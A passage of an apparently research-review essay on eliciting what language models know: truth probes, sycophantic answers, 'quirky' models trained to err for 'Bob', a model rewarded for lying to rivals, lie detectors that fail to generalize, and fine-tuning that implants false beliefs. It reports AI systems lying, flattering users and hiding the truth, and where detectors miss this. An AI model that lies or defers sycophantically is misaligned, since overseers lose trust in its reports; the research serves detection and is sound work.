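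The consistency loss that CCS minimizes cannot prevent this. Any yes-or-no property can reach its minimum, and Farquhar and colleagues also proved that one can convert any probe into a probe for a different property without changing the loss. Suppose a probe reads the reviews correctly and gives 0.9 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative" for a review that Alice dislikes. Replace each probability *p* with 1 − *p*, which gives 0.1 and 0.8. The two originally added up to 1.1 and now add up to 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. Doing this for every review that Alice misjudges, and leaving the rest alone, produces a probe for Alice's opinion. (The proof uses a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

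Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word after "Alice thinks it is", rather than tracking an opinion. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by never stating Alice's view of the text in question. The model had to identify the topics of short texts after seeing examples of Alice's answers. Alice dislikes capitalism, and she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the others mostly gave the right one, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods usually found the real topic. The probes thus matched Alice's opinion instead of the truth much less often when the model had to infer that opinion than when the prompt stated it.

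*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Some used no labels, including CCS and a method that repeatedly gives the model its own guesses as examples. Another was a probe trained with correct labels on an easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. The main task was to pick the correct solution to a school math problem from two options. In one version, the prompt also said a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

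The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by at most 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

But a truthful reporter might also follow the professor. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one solution and assumes that professors are right 90% of the time. If a professor favors the other solution, the model's confidence in its own choice should fall to

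(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

Nothing in the prompt indicated that this professor was right only half the time, so the lost accuracy may come partly from reasonable trust in an expert.

That explanation does not cover Canavan and colleagues' results on political statements. They used public comments from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Even when the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly every method except those that combined many probes gave answers that matched a comment's political leaning better than its correctness. However, a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned whether many of these comments are correct, and a fact it hasn't learned cannot be salient.

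The same work bears on Burns's idea of using confidence to tell a model's own beliefs from human opinion. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and scored both with Llama 3.1 70B. A truth reporter should give the math extreme scores and the opinions middling ones. They measured this as

½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores),

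with equal weight on the two kinds of statement. The result is 1 if the opinions all get the average math score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 0.6, although some ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A confident score was therefore little help in recognizing questions that have a true answer.

### Questions that people get wrong

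Truth does much better when nobody states an opinion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that make sense together to a base model. They give each possible set of labels *D* the score

U(*D*) = *α* · P(*D*) − I(*D*).

P(*D*) adds up the log probability the model assigns to each label given all the other labeled examples. I(*D*) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one math problem as true, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the rest, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

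If 100 labels follow a concept the model recognizes, so that it gives each one a probability of 0.9, P(*D*) is 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5. If they follow no pattern the model can detect and each gets 0.5, P(*D*) is about −69.3. Labels that consistently followed popular belief could score as well as true ones, because the score depends on how easily the model can continue the concept, not on whether the labels are true.

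TruthfulQA tests this with questions that many people answer with a misconception. Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy after fine-tuning on the labels from this search, compared with 92.0% with correct labels and 63.0% for CCS. In the 8-billion-parameter model, even a search that began with only wrong labels lost a moderate amount of accuracy but did not settle on the misconceptions. This is good evidence that truth, or something close to it, can stand out more than popular misconceptions. However, well-informed people wrote the correct answers, so the model might be tracking what such people would say rather than what is true.

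One test used a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on a sample of these pairs. The label-free search reached 79.7%, almost the same as training on correct labels (80.5%). A perfect simulator of the annotators would have scored only about 60%, so the search had found something other than their judgments. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

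The method failed on a preference that Wen, Ankner and colleagues made up. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance, because nothing in the task or in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. The researchers conclude that their method can only bring out concepts already salient to the model. This failure makes the success on misconceptions more informative, since the search evidently does not just find whatever the experimenter has in mind.

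It also shows how much the results depend on the prompt. The repeated guessing that Canavan and colleagues tested is similar to this search but takes less computation. Its labels are about as accurate, and they also became less accurate when the professor was added to the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found that a prompt can also improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, label-free methods did poorly for Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths. The differences were less consistent for two other models. A few words in the prompt can apparently make truth more or less prominent relative to popular belief without changing what the model knows.

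*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on labeled examples with methods that rely on a model's output, such as asking it how likely an answer is to be true. Across 11 models, the probes did far better on misconceptions chosen to mislead but no better on ordinary questions. Popular belief therefore seems to affect what these models say more than what a trained probe can read from them.

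### What a model represents about other people's beliefs

A human simulator needs a representation of what someone believes, separate from what is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories to look for one. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers fitted probes to each attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between words) of Mistral 7B, an open model. One set of probes predicted what was in the pitcher, and the other predicted what Noor thought was in it.

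Many heads, across most layers, carried information about the real contents. Most heads were no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The model's answers also favored reality. It answered 95% of questions about a character's belief correctly when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it. Shifting the activations toward "the character believes this, but it is false" raised the second figure to 66% but lowered the first to 85%. In this small model, reality was more prominent than belief, even when the question was about belief.

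Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, worked out more of the mechanism in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from three families. In a typical prompt, a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. They copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another to find which parts control the answer. They found that the models store colors in one place and select between belief and reality in another.

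Changing the stored color affected answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally, so the model does not separate the two where it stores the color. It selects between them at the end of the question. When Steele and colleagues copied the relevant activations there from a prompt about a different belief, the model always switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it was, never to the color from the other prompt. A different set of activations made it switch to the real color. Removing that set from one model, OLMo 2 7B, reduced its correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%.

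In such a model, the truthful reporter and the human simulator can share nearly all their machinery and differ only in a switch, so the large differences in length that ARC considered nearly disappear. The switch's default setting matters instead, and in these experiments the default was reality. When asked simply what color the cup is, the models gave the real color 75% to 100% of the time. However, the story itself states the real color, so these experiments do not test whether a model would report things that only the predictor has worked out, which is what a SmartVault owner wants to know.

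Other people's beliefs may also become more prominent as models improve. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work on several model families, which found that representations of belief become more reliable as models get larger and with instruction training. Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Choosing among even a million such features would take only 20 bits, but people cannot reliably label all the questions that would supply those bits.

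Beliefs that whole societies once held are closer to common opinion than Noor's mistake about the milk is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false statements each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

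After fine-tuning on 300 answers in each character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B played the characters convincingly, but their false beliefs still scored only 0.43 on the probe, compared with 0.86 for true statements they would also have accepted. When challenged, the model stood by the false beliefs just 14% of the time. This suggests that it kept track of the truth while speaking for someone who was wrong. But fine-tuning had raised the false beliefs' score by only 0.05, so these old beliefs must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods before it. The probe seems to respond partly to how plausible a statement once was, or still sounds.

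Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separates false statements the characters believed from false statements they rejected. It was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. They take this as a sign that the two properties are distinct, but an ordinary angle is weak evidence because two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still rank statements alike. The truth direction also isn't fixed. Training a model on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave much more widely, raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

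### When a model agrees with the user

Truth probes perform worst on answers that a model changes to please someone. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested probes for their five types of truth on such answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In this model, a probe trained on any one type generally worked well on the other four.

To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to learn its own answers. They then asked again, adding a biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate, and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. They paired each lie with a case where the question and biography were the same, but the user made a different suggestion and the model kept its original answer.

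Probes trained on the five types of truth could barely tell these cases apart, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One possible reason is that a user's claimed doctorate led the model to represent the user's answer as true, just as it represents its own answer as true in the paired case. A good truth probe would then score near 0.5, and the model's agreement with the user would not be a lie. Still, a probe trained on sycophantic answers could separate the cases almost perfectly, so the model does represent some difference between an answer it adopted and one it kept. That probe could be detecting falsehood or only deference to the user.

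Post-training makes the problem worse. In the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on other types of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether it causes the behavior. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that giving in on facts and giving in on opinions shared more of their representation in Google's Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

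In another test, Ying and colleagues asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labeled true statements as lies. These labels reverse literal truth, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The ordinary truth probes again scored close to chance, which matches neither pattern. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones more often than not.

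Joint training solved most of this. A single probe trained on all the datasets, including the sycophantic and dishonest ones, did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset were close to chance on others, but that joint training raised their AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91. So one direction can work across all these situations, but researchers need examples of each kind to find it. For sycophantic answers, they need to know which ones contradict the model's own view.

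Shifting the model's activations along the general direction also made correct answers less likely relative to wrong ones. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind. Directions specific to one type of truth raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. A direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more, so the general direction may have mixed facts with deference. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model doesn't rely on the general direction to answer correctly, even though a probe can assemble it from the activations.

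### What each side can take from these results

The results most favorable to the translator come from cases where nobody states an opinion. Ordinary training is often like this, because the prompt contains only a question and the model has to infer what the rater thinks. In the experiments with Alice, probes mostly tracked her opinion instead of the truth when it was stated. When it had to be inferred, about half of the CCS probes and few of the others did so. If models represent raters' opinions just as weakly at the start of post-training, and read questions as being about reality by default, truth has an early advantage.

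That advantage may not last, because thousands of labels from the same raters can teach a model what those raters think. Even a few predictable errors in the labels could outweigh a small difference in salience. Chat models also represent sycophantic answers differently from base models, as we would expect if training favored human simulators, although other changes during post-training could have caused the difference.

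An experiment on partly trained models best supports the view that the answer depends on the details. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. On these examples, "is it true?" and "does it sound true?" have the same answer, just as the truthful reporter and the human simulator agree when the labels have no errors. The researchers then asked the models about misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year.

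They repeated this on many saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from different points in its training. As training went on, the model kept switching between continuing the examples according to what was true and according to what sounded true. More pre-training did not steadily improve the model. These switches can be abrupt. In a similar test, where the answers to some simple arithmetic problems happened to count upward, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of new problems after 2.17 trillion words and word fragments of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard benchmarks were stable throughout.

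Larger models were right more often, but they showed the same switching on harder tasks. Wen, Wu and colleagues suspect that general and superficial ways of answering compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data can influence which one the model uses. The truth test put the labels in the prompt instead of training the model on them. But fine-tuning results varied in a similar way, since training on the same set of insecure code made some versions of the model more misaligned and others slightly less.

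## Is the truth still readable in models trained to answer falsely?

Human labels contain mistakes, so a model that trains on them learns to give some false answers. The model may still represent the truth, in which case a direct translator could report it. But training may also have changed what the model represents as true, and then even a perfect translator would repeat the mistake. To find out which happens, researchers have deliberately trained models to answer falsely and fitted probes to their activations.

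### The quirky models

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. This gave 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob.

Bob's errors follow rules meant to resemble plausible mistakes. He puts a city in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, and he takes the largest city in a region for its capital. In addition, he raises the first digit of the true sum by one. For 274 + 58, he therefore expects 432 instead of 332:

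| Statement in the prompt | Label with Alice | Label with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 274 + 58 = 332 | True | False |
| 274 + 58 = 432 | False | True |
| 274 + 58 = 382 | False | False |

Because of statements like the last one, the model cannot answer for Bob by simply reversing Alice's answer.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the models lightly, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, their rank-8 correction has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% as many as the matrix itself.

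### What the probes recovered

In the simplest test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to the correct answers in Alice's prompts and applied it unchanged to Bob's, where the truth and the model's output can differ. The best of seven probing methods recovered 89% of the gap between a probe for Bob's errors and a probe for the truth, for an AUROC of about 0.85.

They also tested whether probes carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They classed a quarter of each dataset as easy and another quarter as hard. For sums, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. When both sets of prompts named Alice, moving from easy to hard questions lowered the probes' accuracy slightly. The most demanding test changed both the name and the difficulty, as the SmartVault's owner would have to. A probe fitted to Alice's easy questions recovered 75% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, with an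 AUROC of 0.79. Probes recovered more of the gap in more capable base models.

Part of the remaining gap comes from transferring the probe between prompts rather than from missing information. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe with correct labels in Bob's own prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new hard questions, compared with 0.867 for the same procedure in Alice's prompts. Learning Bob's errors had therefore removed almost none of the information that a linear probe can read. Mallen and colleagues call this *context-independent knowledge*, meaning knowledge that stays readable in prompts where the model has learned to output something else.

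Bob's false answers stayed readable too. Probes fitted to them in Bob's prompts tended to keep predicting them in Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. So the model seems to work out what Bob would say even when the prompt doesn't call for it. This counts against the hope that truth has a special status inside the model, because a reporter of Bob's opinion would also have the information it needs in every prompt.

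### Why the truth survived

In one arithmetic dataset, the model has to check statements against "the true sum with its first digit raised by one", which it cannot do without working out something very close to the true sum. The other four arithmetic datasets use the same kind of rule.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the truth survived equally well in datasets where Bob's answers did not depend on it. Bob's rule for hemispheres uses longitude and ignores latitude, which determines the right answer. In another dataset, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob goes by whether the second contains a word like "no" or "never". The best method recovered 91% of the gap on hemispheres and 98% on the sentence pairs, compared with 71% to 94% on the arithmetic datasets.

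A likelier reason is that each model also trained on Alice's prompts, where it had to give the correct answer, so erasing its knowledge would have raised the loss. Ordinary human labels give some of the same protection because most of them are correct, though they give less on subjects where the raters are usually wrong.

The small size of the correction may also have helped. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the best method's recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over every model except the largest. The questions also covered things the models had largely learned in pretraining, such as geography and arithmetic, so the experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge that a model acquires while it is learning to answer falsely.

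### Middle layers and late layers

The results depend on the layer probed. Early layers carried little information about the answer, and probes on middle layers generalized best. In later layers, logistic regression probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

This can happen in the same way as with truth and popular belief. A probe fitted on data where two features agree follows the more prominent one when they conflict. Here the two features are the truth and the answer the model is about to give. In the middle layers, the model may not have computed its answer yet, so a probe can pick up little of it. Near the end, the coming answer is likely to be among the most prominent features in the activations.

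Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance, on the kind of questions it was fitted to, was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its advantage over chance is 0.40, so they would choose the first layer that reaches 0.88. All the recovery figures above were measured at layers chosen this way.

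The fitting method matters as well as the layer. The label-free method CCS and a simpler relative, which uses the direction of greatest variation, rarely switched to following the output, even in layers where supervised probes did. But they were less accurate overall, and each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Because they need no labels, researchers can also fit them to prompts nobody can label. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all of Alice's and Bob's prompts, recovery fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the other method. So even with the same activations available, the fitting procedure can determine whether a reporter follows the truth or the output, which is the kind of inductive bias that matters for the SmartVault.

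Prompt wording also affected recovery. In one model, Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten. Recovery by CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while recovery by logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%.

### Other networks, and anomaly detection

All of these models were transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with a similar transformer trained on the same text. Difference-of-means probes fitted to Alice's easy questions averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on Bob's hard questions in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer.

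The results vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On hemispheres, Mamba's answers to Bob's hard questions had an AUROC of 0.65 against the truth, and the probe reached 0.90. On squaring numbers, Mamba's answers to Alice's hard questions reached 0.77, so it could do some of the problems. But no probe fitted to her easy questions scored above 0.52 on Bob's hard ones.

It is also possible to detect false answers from these models without knowing the true ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on a new question fell outside the usual pattern. For example, if the scores from a single layer averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 4 would be four standard deviations away. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over datasets.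 Detection was weaker on the capitals and authors datasets, where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the detector was apparently responding to more than the name in the prompt.

Detection has not proved dependable. In Mamba the average was between 0.76 and 0.82. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

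### Models rewarded for lying

Quirky models learn from examples of false answers. A model might instead learn by trial and error that false answers are rewarded, which could affect its knowledge differently. Jayabahu tested this with the game about a secret bit. Google's Gemma 2 9B got 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying. With a rival, it got 1.5 points for lying and lost 2 for telling the truth. After training, it lied to the rival in every test case.

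The true bit was still readable at the last layer in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 there. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. This allies-only probe ranked the cases correctly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones, much like the late-layer probes in the quirky models. The probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

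But in this game the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work the bit out. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is consistent with the model computing the bit rather than copying it. However, in three attempts, training by reward never produced a model that lied only to rivals about an inferred bit. The most important case, a model that learned through reward to lie about something it had to work out, remains untested.

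Even where the truth was perfectly readable, it had little effect on the answers. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction the second probe had found, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. A stronger push on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, made it tell rivals the truth in 57% of the cases where the bit was 1, but this may simply be because the push made the model more likely to say 1.

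### Do models trained to lie know better?

We can call a false answer a lie only if we know that the model believes something else. A model that has learned to say the sky is green might still represent it as blue, have come to represent it as green, or produce the words as a reflex. Cooney surveyed seven families of public models trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the contrary belief. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

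Cooney's own 13 models write out their reasoning, which makes the belief easier to check. Some treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, one wrote *je suis allée*, the feminine form. The stronger of the two base models acted on the trained gender in 78% of new situations where gender was relevant, and the other did so in 60%.

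One activation probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same base models when a prompt told them to lie, but only 0.52 on the trained models, barely above chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the signal remained but the cutoff no longer fit. Another probe uses the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt told the model to hide the user's gender, but its median on the trained models was 0.65. Cooney takes this as a sign that fine-tuning had damaged the signal. Earlier results on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues, were also near chance in many settings.

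These results conflict with the quirky-model results less than they seem to. A lie detector has to detect that a statement contradicts the model's belief, whereas Mallen and colleagues' probes only had to recover the right answer to a question. A model could clearly represent the user's gender without also representing that it is lying about it.

A probe's high score can also mislead. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes could tell the copies apart almost perfectly. But fine-tuning strongly changes activations whatever the training data contains, and the honesty probe fell to near chance on reworded questions. The experiment did not test whether the copies trained on wrong answers still represented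 the correct ones.

The experiment on guessing an author's gender, described earlier, gives better evidence of knowledge behind a false answer. The researchers selected 34 persuasive responses in which the model had named the wrong gender. A probe on the model's activations from before it began to reason gave the right gender 74% of the time. Training on such responses had only a weak effect on unrelated tests of honesty. At least in this small sample, a model could learn to contradict its own information on one subject without becoming generally dishonest.

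### When training changes the belief itself

Some training does seem to replace the truth. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a model trains on invented articles, textbook passages and scripts, all written as if a false claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used this method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* to train 25 copies of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim.

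They used a "Jacobian lens", which translates the activations in the middle of a network into the words they make more likely later on, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, these words came up much more often for false claims than for true ones. After a model was trained on documents about a false claim, this signal disappeared for that claim but remained for other false claims. The method detects only signs of disbelief, so it could miss a true fact that remains in the activations without being compared to the false one. Even so, this result is quite different from the one for the quirky models, where a probe could read the truth nearly as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's.

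The main difference is probably that the truth is never the right answer in the documents. A quirky model has to retain the truth to answer correctly for Alice, whereas a model trained on thousands of documents repeating the same false claim can lower its loss by replacing the fact it had learned. The damage can also spread, since the models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

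In the experiments reported in *Believe It or Not* (2025), models adopted false claims from their training documents even when every document began with a disclaimer. One version of the disclaimer described the contents as a false set of facts. The disclaimers weakened the effect only for egregious claims. This finding is uncomfortable because raters' mistakes are mostly plausible. It suggests that the truth is more likely to remain readable where the model has overwhelming evidence for it than where a rater's mistake sounds reasonable.

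A person's answer to a question is weaker evidence about the world than thousands of articles, and a model can learn that raters make a claim without learning that the claim is true. But if raters repeatedly make the same errors on a subject, training could change the predictor as well as teach the model to simulate people. The translator would then report the errors because the predictor had learned them.

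### From readable truth to truthful answers

The quirky models learned to give false answers, but this is weak evidence about which reporter training favors. When Bob's name was in the prompt, the labels were wrong by design, so only a model that reproduced his errors could fit them. The probes fitted to Alice's prompts are more informative, because on those prompts the truth and the model's output fit the labels equally well. In middle layers, these probes usually tracked the truth rather than the model's output.

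This is good news for a developer who attaches a separate reporter to the middle of a network, roughly as ARC imagined. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary post-training, which rewards or penalizes the final output and adjusts every layer accordingly, without confining the model to the layers where truth is easiest to find.

One experiment comes closer to ordinary training, because its reporter is the model's own answer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models told under pressure, in role-play or to please a user, then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model without this training. The models seem to have learned what each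 type of lie looks like instead of using their own knowledge. The labels may explain part of the failure, since a second check by another model changed about a quarter of them. A model may also have no access to the reasons behind some of its own answers.

The quirky models are also easier to read than a human simulator would be, because a name in the prompt shows when the answers will be false. Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model always uses a mechanism that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. A human simulator fits this description, so it has no truthful mode for a probe to learn from, although the predictor underneath may still represent the truth. They proposed training models on more natural supervision, such as people's ratings, perhaps with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are unreliable. Researchers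 could then look for cases where a model repeats an error from its training data while its activations still contain the right answer.

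## Do models copy the errors of weak supervisors?

The quirky models learned false answers that followed rules written by the experimenters. Ordinary labels, however, come from raters who are mostly right and whose mistakes nobody has marked. If the theoretical argument from label errors is right, a strong model will copy these mistakes once it has enough labels. To measure this, researchers need raters who are worse at the task than the model, and correct answers that they save for testing.

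### Labels for the easy questions only

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposes a test with French text that avoids label errors, because raters label only grammar and definitions, while the model is tested on tone. Since some subjects are harder than others, he suggests comparing two models on the same subject, one trained on it and one not.

He wanted only three to five kinds of question, although networks usually generalize better from a thousand, because the situation he worried about has only four: questions people answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions where careful people err but thorough analysis finds the mistake, and questions people never get right. A model has to generalize to the last kind without training on it.

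Christiano expected systems like GPT-3 to show more mundane failures if trained without consistency checks. He believed the human simulator would not come up in these systems but would eventually become a severe problem. Good results from such a system would therefore have left the simulator as the main remaining reason for pessimism. He also noted that honest answers about French resemble text that people write, while convincing nonsense about French does not. Pretraining might favor honesty for that reason alone, and the advantage would vanish on questions no human can answer. A model that plays Go and explains its positions in English would be a cleaner test.

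*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models, which score answers in place of a human rater, on 69 cases in which the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. By default, the reward models favored answers in the style of characters common in internet text instead of learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. This behavior matches neither the truthful reporter nor the human simulator, and it looks like the mundane kind of failure Christiano expected. Methods that read the reward models' internal representations generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still often failed to distinguish following instructions from behavior that merely accompanied it in training.

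Results on exam questions were much better. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using school science, college science and mathematics, trivia and word problems. Their measure resembles PGR but starts from the same model without any training examples:

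SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or nothing. If those accuracies were 58%, 60% and 50%, training on easy questions would recover 80% of the gap between no training and training on hard questions. Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100%, often with only ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples may lead a model to answer from its representation of truth, which should work the same way at every level of difficulty. Recovery fell as the training questions became easier relative to the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

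Easy questions can even be better training data than hard ones when raters make mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues assumed that raters mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data.

This is limited evidence for truthful reporting. The benchmark writers knew the answers to the hard questions too, so a model that predicted what they would say would score as well as one that reported the truth. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, and they could not test questions that people cannot answer.

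Burns and colleagues, whose weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI are the main evidence on copying, got a less encouraging result with chess. They fine-tuned models on correctly labeled puzzles that are easy for people, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

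### A small model as the rater

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues replaced the rater with a small model. They fine-tuned this supervisor on correct labels, then had it label new examples for a larger model, the student. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, even students with very weak supervisors recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% for some pairs of supervisors and students that were close in size. Recovery was poorest on the task closest to ordinary post-training, predicting which of two chatbot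 answers a person preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on that task and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels for it are human preferences, so even full recovery would have meant predicting raters well.

To see how far the students copied mistakes, Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A student that got every question right would agree with it 70% of the time. If the two agree 85% of the time, they must both be wrong on at least 15% of the questions, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes. On every task and at every size, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the supervisor's errors.

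Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues had not expected this, because larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they train on. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data. A larger model is also more likely to represent the right answer clearly, which would also explain the result. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for human raters because a large model may fit human errors easily.

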